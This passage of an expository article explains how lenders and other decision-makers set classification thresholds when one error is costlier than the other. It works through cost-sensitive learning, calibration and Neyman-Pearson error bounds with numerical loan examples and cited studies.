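# Weighing misclassification costs or bounding an error rate: how to set decision rules in lending and elsewhere when one mistake is worse than the other

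## Why do the two kinds of mistake in a decision count differently?

Asymmetric classification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with yes-or-no decisions in which one kind of mistake matters more than the other. Consumer lending is a standard example. A lender must approve or refuse each applicant, who would either repay the loan or default. If the lender approves someone who defaults, it loses some or all of the money it lent. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it gives up the profit on the loan, as *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) notes in a mortgage example, and the applicant goes without whatever the loan was for.

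The same pattern occurs outside finance. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, give two examples. In a tumour biopsy, calling a malignant sample benign is worse than the reverse, and in a spam filter, deleting a genuine message is worse than letting junk through. In such cases, a decision-maker who only tries to be right as often as possible can make far too many of the worse mistakes.

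### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of two classes using the information available about it. In lending, a statistical model usually turns the application (income, payment history, existing debts) into a single number, the score, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off, the threshold. If the scores of borrowers who repay and those who default never overlapped, some threshold would avoid all mistakes. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt point out in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* that real scores almost always overlap. A low threshold then approves many people who will default, and a high one rejects many who would have repaid.

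The priority class is the class that the decision-maker considers worse to misclassify. For a lender, it normally consists of the applicants who would default, and the base rate is their share of all applicants. The type I error is the share of the priority class that the classifier gets wrong, which here is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. The type II error is the share of the other class that it gets wrong, which here is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses.

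The more familiar labels "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because authors disagree about which answer is positive. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in the law article *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call a decision positive when it benefits the person concerned, so a loan to a defaulter is a false positive. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, aim to detect serious delinquency, so the same loan is a false negative. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, therefore avoid both terms and use type I and type II errors, with default as the first class.

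### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of applicants would default. Their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1) for short. The scores of would-be repayers follow N(2,1), the same bell curve moved two units up. The lender approves every applicant whose score exceeds t. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

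type I error = 1 − Φ(t)

type II error = Φ(t − 2)

At t = 1, halfway between the two means, both error rates are 15.9%, but the numbers of mistakes differ because more applicants would repay than default. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 would default and 900 would repay, so the lender approves 16 defaulters and refuses 143 repayers. About 2% of the borrowers it approves default.

Other thresholds give other combinations. Counts in the table are per 1,000 applicants.

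| Threshold | Type I error | Type II error | Defaulters approved | Repayers refused | All mistakes | Default rate among approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| t = −0.10 | 54.0% | 1.8% | 54 | 16 | 70 | 5.8% |
| t = 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 16 | 143 | 159 | 2.1% |
| t = 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2 | 450 | 452 | 0.5% |

As t moves from one end of the scale to the other, the pair of error rates traces out a curve. Statisticians call it the ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic, a name that comes from signal processing. In the example its equation is

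type II error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − type I error) − 2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. (Textbooks usually plot one minus one of the errors, which turns the picture over without changing what is in it.) Moving the threshold only moves the lender along this curve, so that fewer approved defaulters always means more refused repayers. Lowering both error rates at once takes a better score, one that pulls the two groups further apart.

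### Why counting mistakes is a poor guide

The obvious way to pick a point on the curve is to make as few mistakes as possible. Li and Tong's paper sets out what this amounts to:

overall error = base rate × type I error + (1 − base rate) × type II error

The overall error rate weights each class's error rate by the size of the class. It does not include the harm a mistake does, so if the priority class is rare, errors in that class have little effect on the total.

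In the worked example, lowering the threshold slightly admits more repayers and more defaulters. The total number of mistakes falls as long as the newly admitted include more repayers than defaulters. It is lowest where the two are equal, at 0.1 × φ(t) = 0.9 × φ(t − 2), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Solving for t gives 1 − ½ ln 9, or about −0.10. Compared with t = 1, this threshold cuts the mistakes from 159 to 70, but it approves 54 of the 100 defaulters. If the base rate of default is 1% instead of 10%, the same calculation puts the threshold at about −1.30, and the lender approves 90% of those who would default, although the score is as informative as before.

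Song and colleagues worked with Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom became seriously delinquent, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. A rule that passes everybody would be right 93.3% of the time. Song and colleagues trained a standard support vector machine, a method that looks for a boundary between two classes, and it missed every delinquent borrower. When they weighted a missed delinquent four times as heavily as a false alarm, it missed 64% of them. One method on one dataset cannot show how often a classifier misses the whole class, but the overall error weights each class by its share of the data, so minimizing it pushes toward this outcome whenever the class of interest is small.

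Fan and colleagues point out that class proportions need not reflect the relative importance of the two errors, so a classifier that minimises overall error can have an undesirably high rate of either one. A lender also cares about money, so counting mistakes is not enough. In the loan simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, a successful loan earns $300 and a default costs $700. A rule that treats the two mistakes as equal is therefore too lenient for the lender's purposes, and the most profitable threshold in the worked example is somewhat above −0.10.

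Another popular measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), has a related weakness. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. In the example it is a respectable 92%, and it stays at 92% whether the lender approves nearly everyone or nearly no one. It measures the quality of the score but does not show where to put the threshold. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) reports that developers of risk assessments for courts and probation services nevertheless rely heavily on it. The paper cites a validation study of a youth assessment in Hennepin County that does not examine either kind of error.

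### The default rate among approved loans

The last column of the table needs care, because it is easy to confuse with the type I error. Write π for the base rate, e₁ for the type I error and e₂ for the type II error. Then

default rate among approved loans = π·e₁ / [π·e₁ + (1 − π)(1 − e₂)]

The default rate is the number of defaulters the lender approved divided by the number of all applicants it approved. At t = 1 this is 0.0159 / (0.0159 + 0.7572), or roughly 2%. The type I error is nearly eight times as large because it divides the same 16 defaulters by the 100 applicants who would default, rather than by the 773 who got a loan.

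The type I error and the default rate among approved loans can also move independently. If the share of applicants who would default rises to 30% and the scores within each group stay the same, the threshold t = 1 still produces a type I error of 15.9%, but the default rate among approved loans rises from 2% to 7.5%. A modest default rate can also accompany a high type I error. With the original mix of applicants, fewer than 6% of approved borrowers default at t = −0.10, which might look acceptable, yet the rule approves more than half of the applicants who would default.

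Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, give the same warning for disease screening. Healthy people may make up only a small fraction of those who test positive even though the test flags a large proportion of the healthy people it classifies, so reliable labels do not guarantee low error rates within each class. In lending, the confusion also has a practical source. A lender can calculate the default rate from its own books once the loans have run their course, but it has to estimate the type I error because the applicants it refused never had the chance to default. Setting a target for defaults in the portfolio therefore does not set any particular bound on the type I error.

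### Who decides which mistake is worse?

Everything so far has taken the lender's side. Song and colleagues do the same when they write that a missed defaulter costs far more than a rejected good customer, which is plausible as a description of a lender's accounts. Fan and colleagues separate the lender's viewpoint from the applicant's, describing default as the class that organisations want to avoid and non-default as the outcome that individuals favour. A creditworthy applicant has little reason to care how many defaulters the lender approves. For that applicant, the worse mistake is a wrongful refusal, so the priority class is the people who would repay.

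Swapping the priority class changes which rules look good, though the arithmetic stays the same. The threshold of −0.10 looks careless to the lender, but it refuses only 1.8% of the people who would repay, so an advocate for borrowers might be quite content with it.

Applicants also do not all stand to lose the same amount. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that refusing a qualified poor applicant is worse, from the applicant's point of view, than refusing a qualified rich one, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person. Lenient decisions can also harm applicants. Cofone and Strandburg observe that borrowers who receive credit they cannot repay may end up in worse financial trouble than before, and that their defaults can feed back into credit scores as further evidence against the groups they belong to. An applicant who would default therefore does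 not clearly benefit from the lender's mistake, so it is too simple to say that lenders want strict rules and applicants want loose ones.

Cofone and Strandburg argue more broadly that when a mediocre classifier makes many more mistakes of one kind than of the other, either somebody chose that imbalance or nobody thought about it, and in both cases the decision-maker should have to justify it. Some imbalances are easy to justify. Criminal courts work on the principle that freeing ten guilty people is better than punishing one innocent person. With food stamps, refusing a family in need is almost certainly worse than helping one that could have managed without them. Both examples favour the individual whose case is under review. The lender's version of the loan problem favours refusal, so it needs a justification of its own.

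Lenders left to rank the mistakes themselves might refuse large numbers of people who would have repaid, purely to keep defaults down. One motive Cofone and Strandburg suggest is that a supervisor may notice a bad decision to grant something more easily than a bad decision to withhold it. They think this degree of caution may suit some kinds of credit and not others. Student loans, for instance, may deserve a more generous rule because education also benefits people other than the borrower. Lenders can also be reckless, as they were before the subprime mortgage crisis, when they arranged their transactions to profit from excessive risk.

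Cofone and Strandburg concede that an imbalance may have an innocent cause, such as one kind of mistake being easier to avoid. They also offer no way to calculate the right degree of imbalance and rely instead on the public's rough sense of what it should be. Many institutions have not stated even a rough view. Most justice systems, according to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, take no explicit position on which error is worse, let alone by how much.

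Naming a priority class establishes which mistake matters more, but not how much more. There are two main methods for deciding that. Cost-sensitive learning assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and looks for the classifier with the lowest expected total cost, so a lender using it has to say how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one default. Neyman-Pearson classification, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, fixes the highest type I error that the decision-maker will accept and then minimizes the type II error within that limit. A lender using this method has to say what share of would-be defaulters it is prepared to approve.

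## How does a classifier take the costs of its mistakes into account?

Cost-sensitive learning begins with a cost matrix, a table that puts a cost on every combination of decision and outcome. A loan decision has four such combinations. Suppose a lender loses 5 units of money on each borrower who defaults, earns 1 unit on each who repays, and neither gains nor loses when it refuses someone. With the profit written as a negative cost, the matrix is

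| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The lender does not know which column an applicant belongs in, but a model can estimate p, the probability that the applicant will default. The expected cost of approval is then 5p − (1 − p), and the expected cost of refusal is 0. Approval has the lower expected cost when 5p < 1 − p, or p < 1/6.

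Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for any two-class cost matrix. Let a be the extra cost of approving a defaulter instead of refusing, and b the extra cost of refusing a repayer instead of approving. The lender should approve when p·a < (1 − p)·b, or

p < b / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + a/b)

The cost ratio is a/b. When it is 1, the probability cut-off is 1/2, and when it is 5, the cut-off is 1/6. A lender using the 1/6 cut-off rejects an applicant with a 20% chance of default, even though that person will probably repay. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank that declines a large card payment although it is most likely legitimate.

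In the worked example, where 10% of applicants would default, Bayes' rule turns a score s into odds of default:

odds of default = (1/9) × e^(2 − 2s)

A probability of 1/6 is the same as odds of 1 to 5. Setting the odds to 1/5 and solving for the score gives t = 1 − ½ ln(9/5), or about 0.71. At that threshold the type I error is 24% and the type II error is 9.8%. The table below compares this threshold with those from the earlier table. The last column gives the total cost per 1,000 applicants, counting 5 for each defaulter approved and 1 for each repayer refused, and is calculated from unrounded figures.

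| Threshold | Defaulters approved | Repayers refused | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| t = −0.10 (fewest mistakes) | 54 | 16 | 286 |
| t = 0.71 (lowest cost) | 24 | 88 | 208 |
| t = 1 | 16 | 143 | 222 |
| t = 2 | 2 | 450 | 461 |

The cut-off of 1/6 applies to the riskiest applicant the lender still accepts. Most approved borrowers are much safer, and only 2.9% of all approved borrowers default.

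The 24% is a by-product of the calculation. If the base rate of default rises to 30% and the scores within each group stay the same, the probability cut-off is still 1/6, but the same score now means a higher risk. The threshold therefore rises to 1.38, which lowers the type I error to 8.4% and raises the type II error to 27%.

### Why only the ratio matters

A lender that loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a good loan makes the same decisions as one that loses $500 and earns $100. Multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number only changes the unit, as Elkan notes, and adding the same amount to every entry only changes the baseline. A $50 processing fee on every application, for instance, doesn't affect who should get a loan. The cut-off depends only on the ratio a/b. In the loan simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, a default costs $700 and a good loan earns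 $300, so the ratio is 7 to 3 and the cut-off is 30%, which means a threshold of about 0.33 in the worked example.

In the cost matrix, each mistake must cost more than the correct decision would for the same person. If refusing a repayer were no worse than approving one, the lender would do best to refuse everybody and would not need a model. All the entries must also use the same baseline, but those in the matrix published with a widely used German credit dataset do not. The ratio is enough to decide each case, but the lender needs the actual amounts to know how much its mistakes cost in total.

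*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods for applying a cost matrix by when they introduce the costs. Some build the costs into the data before training, others into the quantity that the algorithm minimises during training, and others into the cut-off afterwards. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, all three approaches would lead to the same decisions.

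### Before training: changing the mix of cases

Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, so in effect they use a probability cut-off of 1/2. A lender that wants a cut-off of 1/6 can leave the algorithm alone and change the mix of past borrowers it learns from. Elkan proved how large the change must be. To make an algorithm with a built-in cut-off of p₀ act as if its cut-off were p*, the lender multiplies the number of repayers in the training data by

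[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

With p* = 1/6 and p₀ = 1/2, the factor is 1/5. Of 1,000 past borrowers, the lender keeps all 100 who defaulted and a random 180 of the 900 who repaid. Deleting four in five repayers multiplies the odds of default by five for every kind of applicant, so an applicant whose true odds are 1 to 5 has even odds in the reduced data. The lender can get the same effect without discarding data by giving each repayer a weight of 1/5 or by including each defaulter five times.

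A common alternative is to balance the two classes, with as many repayers as defaulters. In the example, that means keeping 100 of the 900 repayers, a factor of 1/9, which is equivalent to setting a cost ratio of 9. If only 1% of borrowers defaulted, the equivalent ratio would be 99. A lender that balances its data therefore treats a default as worse the rarer defaults are, whatever a default really costs.

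Elkan doubted that resampling achieves much even with the right factor. A naive Bayes classifier describes each class separately and then combines the descriptions with the base rate. Resampling changes only the base rate, which the lender could adjust afterwards with a formula. Decision trees split the data into ever smaller groups, and Elkan showed that one standard way of choosing the splits ignores the class mix, while the others depend on it only a little. The mix matters more when the algorithm prunes the finished tree. If one class is rare, pruning can leave a single group that assigns everyone to the common class. Elkan advised training on the data as they are, skipping most of the pruning, and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities.

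The theorem also requires that the distribution of cases within each class stay the same. SMOTE, a popular resampling method, violates this requirement because it creates new members of the rare class at points between existing ones, which changes what that class looks like as well as how common it is. Liu (2026) accordingly found in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that the formula that corrects probabilities after random deletion does not work after SMOTE.

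### During training: weighting the mistakes

Most classifiers learn by adjusting their parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the current predictions fit the training data. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid. A confident wrong prediction therefore incurs a large loss. The cost-sensitive version multiplies each term by the cost of that kind of mistake:

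loss = −a · ln(p) for a defaulter

loss = −b · ln(1 − p) for a repayer

Suppose that a fraction q of applicants with a certain profile would default. The prediction that minimises the average weighted loss for this profile is

p = a·q / [a·q + b·(1 − q)]

At a cost ratio of 5 and a true default probability of 1/6, the formula gives 1/2. The right cut-off for the weighted model is therefore the ordinary 1/2, and the model's output is no longer the probability of default. The formula also shows why weighting cases is equivalent to copying them in proportion to their cost, as Vanderschueren and colleagues point out.

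A model can be trained more directly on the expected cost, which is a·(1 − p) for a defaulter and b·p for a repayer. Because this loss is linear in p, a sufficiently flexible model minimizes it by predicting 0 or 1 for each profile, depending on which side of the cost cut-off the profile falls, so it learns decisions and hardly estimates probabilities.

Weighting makes the biggest difference when the model is too simple to fit every region of the data well. A straight-line model of default risk has to fit some applicants badly, and the weights help determine which ones. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) makes a related argument for losses that target the decision, because a limited model may be unable to capture the fine-grained probabilities behind cross-entropy.

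A very flexible model may barely respond to the weights. If a deep network can separate the two classes perfectly in its training data, it can push the loss on every case towards zero without trading off one case against another, so the weights make little difference. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that weighting has little lasting effect on separable data. Defaults and repayments overlap too much to be separated among new applicants, but a large enough model can still memorise the borrowers it trained on.

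### After training: moving the cut-off

The remaining option is to train an ordinary model, use it to estimate each applicant's probability of default, and approve everyone below 1/(1 + a/b). The lender can then change the costs later without retraining the model. This approach depends on the model being calibrated, which means, for example, that about 10% of applicants with a predicted default probability of 10% actually default.

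A model can rank applicants correctly but be poorly calibrated, with every probability wrong. If it reports half the true odds of default, a lender that means to apply a cost ratio of 5 actually applies 2.5 and, in the worked example, approves 36% of would-be defaulters instead of 24%. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

The most avoidable form of this problem is counting the costs twice. Suppose the lender removes repayers from the training data to reflect the 5:1 cost ratio, then forgets this and applies the 1/6 cut-off to the new model's output. The model's reported odds of default are five times the true ones, so the lender is in effect using a cost ratio of 25. In the worked example, the threshold rises to 1.51 and the lender refuses 31% of the people who would repay. Its mistakes cost 314 per 1,000 applicants,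 more than the 286 they would have cost if it had ignored costs altogether.

Two common methods correct the model's probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's output into observed default frequencies, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. The lender fits either one on cases that the model did not see in training. Neither method reverses the order of any two applicants, so the ranking barely changes. The lender can also do without probabilities, try many cut-offs on a separate set of past loans, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This requires enough past defaults to distinguish a good cut-off from one that did well by chance.

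Liu measured how much resampling damages calibration and how well the repairs work, using two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Ordinary training gave a gap of 5.2 percentage points. Class weights widened it to 5.8, SMOTE to 6.1, and randomly deleting examples of the common class to 18.6. Platt scaling after SMOTE reduced the gap to 2.1 points. On the German credit data, which covers 1,000 applicants, the gap was 9.3 points with ordinary training, 18.1 after deletion, and 4.3 after SMOTE followed by isotonic regression.

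The small effect of class weights is surprising, given that the formula above predicts a large distortion. This is probably because Liu let the trees in one of the models grow until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, which left the weights little to change. The worst result was a gap of 39.5 points on a dataset where the common class outnumbered the rare one 70 to 1. Liu attributes this gap mainly to the size of the training set, which deletion had reduced to about 50 cases. The evidence is that a comparison model trained on an equally small sample did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having little data from the effect of changing the class mix.

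### When the cost depends on the size of the loan

So far every default has cost the same. In practice a default on a large loan usually costs more than one on a small loan, and the expected-cost rule deals with this by using a separate a and b for each case. Elkan gives an example with card payments. The bank gains $20 by blocking a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by annoying a customer whose payment was legitimate. If it lets a payment of x dollars through, it loses x if the payment was fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it was not. The bank should then block the payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

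(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

For a $10 payment that is 40%, for $100 it is 15%, and for $1,000 it is under 4%.

Loans differ from card payments because both costs tend to grow with the amount. If a lender loses 60% of the principal on a default and earns 12% on a good loan, the ratio is 5 to 1 for every loan and the cut-off stays at 1/6. The cut-off depends on the size of the loan only when the two costs grow at different rates. If refusing a good customer also costs the lender $200 in future business, whatever the size of the loan, the cut-off is 27% for a $2,000 loan and 18% for a $20,000 loan. The lender should therefore accept riskier applicants for small loans than for large ones.

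Training can also account for loan-specific costs by weighting each past loan by its own cost. Using the same pair of costs for every loan only shifts a straight boundary between approval and refusal, whereas individual costs can also rotate it, because characteristics associated with large loans then count for more.

### Which route works best in practice?

Vanderschueren and colleagues compared the routes on nine public datasets, three from credit scoring and the rest from fraud detection, marketing and customer retention. They combined three types of model with three losses (ordinary cross-entropy, weighted cross-entropy and expected cost) and tried nine ways of setting the cut-off. Their main measure was savings, the share of costs that a model avoids compared with treating every case as positive or every case as negative, whichever costs less. The table gives average savings over the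 nine datasets.

| Loss used in training | Model | Cut-off of 1/2 | Case-specific cost cut-off | Case-specific cut-off after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Logistic regression | 6% | 36% | 35% |
| Ordinary | Neural network | 12% | 41% | 40% |
| Ordinary | Gradient boosting | 13% | 41% | 40% |
| Weighted | Logistic regression | 37% | 14% | 36% |
| Weighted | Neural network | 40% | 13% | 36% |
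| Weighted | Gradient boosting | 32% | 30% | 37% |
| Expected cost | Logistic regression | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Expected cost | Neural network | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| Expected cost | Gradient boosting | 38% | 39% | 36% |

The simplest method, training without costs and then setting a cut-off for each case from its own costs, gave the best results. An ordinary neural network saved 41% this way, compared with 35% using one cut-off based on average costs and 12% using a cut-off of 1/2. The cost-weighted models did well at 1/2, but lost most or some of that advantage when Vanderschueren and colleagues also applied the cost cut-off, which counted the costs twice. They recovered after calibration. Models trained on expected cost gave much the same savings at every cut-off, as one would expect if they mostly predict values near 0 or 1.

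Several of the leading combinations are only a point or two apart, and the averages cover very different kinds of business, so the exact order at the top means little. The difference between a sensible cut-off and a careless one is far larger. Using the share of positive cases as the cut-off, which amounts to balancing the classes, saved only 9% with an ordinary logistic regression. With a weighted one, it cost more than twice as much as the better blanket policy. Cost-sensitive training did beat ordinary training for logistic regression, the least flexible model, with savings of 38% against 36%. Vanderschueren and colleagues note that this fits earlier theory that training with costs can help when the model has the wrong form.

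A companion paper, *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning* (2022), by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, used the same data to test whether training needs individual costs or only class averages. At a cut-off of 1/2, using individual costs raised savings by three to seven percentage points for five of the six cost-trained models and made no difference for the sixth. The models trained on individual costs were usually slightly worse at ranking cases and avoiding errors. That trade-off is reasonable for a lender that cares about money, though more of its customers may receive a wrong decision.

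A lender may also be unsure of its costs when it trains the model. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) replaced the fixed costs with a probability distribution over possible costs and used the expected cost as the loss. They modelled the relative cost of the two mistakes with the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The resulting losses include squared error and, as a limiting case, cross-entropy. The obvious strategy would be to train with the same cost distribution as in evaluation.

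It rarely worked best in the experiment, which compared 63 such losses under 99 assumptions about costs on six image-recognition tasks (Komisarenko, 2026, *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*). The most reliable loss was based on nearly equal costs and little uncertainty, and it ranked among the ten best for 53% of the assumptions. It also beat cross-entropy and two other standard losses in most comparisons, though less reliably when the assumed costs were very unequal. The choice of loss therefore seems to affect how well a deep network learns in general, apart from any costs the loss is supposed to represent. The tasks had balanced or mildly unbalanced classes and involved no loan data, so this loss may not do as well in lending.

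Results from a single dataset can mislead. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, first tested random forests, a method that averages many decision trees, on a well-known set of card transactions and found that tuning the cut-off did not help. Across 45 other tasks, random forests gained more from tuning than any other type of model. A model's calibration error was almost unrelated to how much it gained. However, Musayev tuned the cut-offs to maximise F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms but does not include costs, and 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data. This weak relation therefore does not show that a lender can apply a cost formula to uncalibrated probabilities. The study does suggest testing a cut-off on one's own past cases rather than relying on somebody else's benchmark.

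In the broadest recent comparison, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (July 2026), Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal ran seven types of model on 15 datasets, with and without calibration, and counted a missed case of the rare class as ten times as costly as a false alarm. The average cost per case was 0.682 with a cut-off of 1/2 and 0.510 with the cost-based cut-off of 1/11. They report that the average fell to 0.313 when unclear cases could also be sent to a human reviewer at a cost of 0.5 each.

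The figure for human review should be read with caution. According to the paper's summary table, the method passed 72% of cases to reviewers, whose work alone would cost 0.36 per case at that price. The table also gives an average cost of 0.021, which cannot include the reviewers' work, and puts the cost cut-off at 0.340 instead of 0.510. The main calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, though Singh and colleagues report that the savings hold if reviewers err in fewer than 18% of cases. On Taiwanese credit card data, human review reduced costs by 13.6% compared with the cost cut-off, about a third of the average improvement they report across all the datasets.

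## How can one error rate be kept below a fixed bound?

A lender that cannot put a price on a default can set a limit α on its type I error instead. The task is then to

minimise the type II error, subject to type I error ≤ α

Fan and colleagues report that several loan companies already work this way.

In the worked example, the type I error at threshold t is 1 − Φ(t), so a bound of 10% requires a threshold of at least 1.28. A higher threshold would refuse more repayers than necessary, so the lender sets it at 1.28 and refuses 24% of repayers. Tightening the bound to 5% raises the threshold to 1.64 and the share of repayers refused to 36%. With a bound of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 and the share is 63%.

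This calculation does not use the base rate. If the share of would-be defaulters rises from 10% to 30%, the threshold does not change, whereas the cost-minimising threshold rose from 0.71 to 1.38. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, count this as a clear advantage because the mix of classes in the training data often differs from the mix in the population. For example, a cancer research institute sees far more cancer than a family doctor does, and engineers often have to break machines deliberately to get data on broken ones.

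The calculation assumes that the lender knows both bell curves and that a threshold on a single score is the best kind of rule.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson found the best form of rule in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), while working on scientific hypotheses. They looked for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, without hoping to learn whether any single hypothesis was true. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. They compared balancing these two errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, where the answer depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

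In lending, the hypothesis is that the applicant would default, and the lender rejects that hypothesis by approving the loan. Approving an applicant who would default is therefore a type I error, which Neyman and Pearson called an error of the first kind.

Their solution relies on the likelihood ratio. Let f₀(x) measure how common an applicant's profile x is among would-be defaulters, and f₁(x) how common it is among would-be repayers. Then

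L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

The lender chooses a cut-off k so that approving everyone whose L(x) exceeds k gives a type I error equal to α. According to the lemma, no other rule with the same type I error has a lower type II error.

Approving everyone with profile x adds f₀(x) to the type I error rate, which may not exceed α, and lowers the type II error rate by f₁(x). To lower the type II error rate as much as possible, the lender approves profiles in descending order of the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), stopping when the type I error rate reaches α.

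The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival rule that has the same type I error. Both rules approve the same share of would-be defaulters, so they still do after the profiles that both approve are set aside. In the profiles that only the likelihood-ratio rule approves, f₁ is greater than k times f₀. In those that only the rival approves, f₁ is no greater than k times f₀. The rival therefore cannot approve a larger share of the would-be repayers.

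In the worked example, L(s) = e^(2s − 2) rises with the score, so the best rule is a threshold on the score. At t = 1.28, the cut-off k on L(s) is about 1.8. The same rule minimizes a weighted sum of the two error rates in which the type I rate counts k times as much as the type II rate, so a bound on the type I rate corresponds to a cost ratio.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary credit models. For any given base rate, the probability of repayment rises with L(x), so a model that estimates this probability well ranks applicants in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The lender can train the model in the usual way and needs the bound only to set the threshold. If many applicants share a score, there may be no threshold that gives a type I error rate of exactly α. Under the full lemma, the lender then decides borderline cases at random, with the probability of approval chosen to bring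 the rate to α, though most lenders would presumably prefer to accept a slightly lower type I error rate.

### Learning from past cases

A real lender has records of past borrowers instead of two known curves. Scott and Nowak credit Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel with developing the first theory for this situation in 2002. As Rigollet and Tong (2011) describe it in *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints*, the 2002 procedure starts with a fixed collection of classifiers. It keeps those whose observed type I error is at most α + ε/2, where ε is a small tolerance, and picks the one with the lowest observed type II error. With high probability, the true type I error is then at most α + ε, and the type II error is close to the best that the collection allows.

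Scott and Nowak improved on this by shrinking the tolerance and using a richer collection of classifiers as the sample grows. They proved that both error rates then converge to those of the best possible rule. They also point out that no method can guarantee the bound with certainty, because an unlucky random sample can produce a very bad classifier.

A bank that has committed to 10% may not be satisfied with 10% plus a tolerance. Rigollet and Tong therefore subtract the tolerance from the bound. They require the observed type I error, measured with a smoother loss that never understates it, to be at most α − κ/√n, where n is the number of priority-class cases and κ depends on the violation rate δ. The true type I error is then below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

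This margin is very wide. In one of the simplest cases, the method combines two basic classifiers and uses the hinge loss, the loss used in support vector machines. With δ = 5%, κ is about 11.8. If the lender has data on fewer than roughly 14,000 past defaulters, the margin is then more than ten percentage points, and no classifier can satisfy the tightened version of a 10% bound.

### Why matching the observed error to α fails

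A more obvious method is to set the threshold so that a share α of past defaulters would have passed. Suppose the lender has 100 defaulters it did not use to train the model and wants a type I error of at most 10%. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the 90th, so that 10 of them pass.

Let q be the score that 10% of all would-be defaulters exceed. The lender breaks the bound if its threshold is below q, which happens when at least 90 of the 100 sampled defaulters score below q. Each does so with probability 90%, so on average 90 do, and the lender breaks the bound with probability 58%. With a larger sample the overshoot becomes smaller, but the probability of overshooting stays close to one half.

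Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using a simulation with the same two bell curves as the worked example. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half from the priority class, and chose thresholds with an observed type I error of at most 5%. The true error exceeded 5% for about half of the thresholds. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed error over five parts of the data, did no better. When they chose thresholds from an ROC curve drawn from separate test data, the true error still exceeded 5% for about 30% of them.

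### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li's remedy is to leave a margin of exactly the right size. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that produces a score, from logistic regression to random forests. For a lender it has five steps:

1. Split the past defaulters at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on one half together with all the past repayers.
3. Use the model to score the n defaulters in the other half, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
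4. For each rank k, calculate the probability that a threshold at the k-th score would break the bound:

   v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j)

5. Take the lowest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and approve applicants who score above the k-th score.

The formula in step 4 generalises the argument about the 90th score. A threshold at the k-th score is too low when at least k of the n held-out defaulters score below q, and the number who do so follows a binomial distribution. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j defaulters out of n. For 100 held-out defaulters and a bound of 10%, the formula gives these probabilities:

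| Threshold | Held-out defaulters who pass | Probability that the true type I error exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90th score | 10 | 58% |
| 91st score | 9 | 45% |
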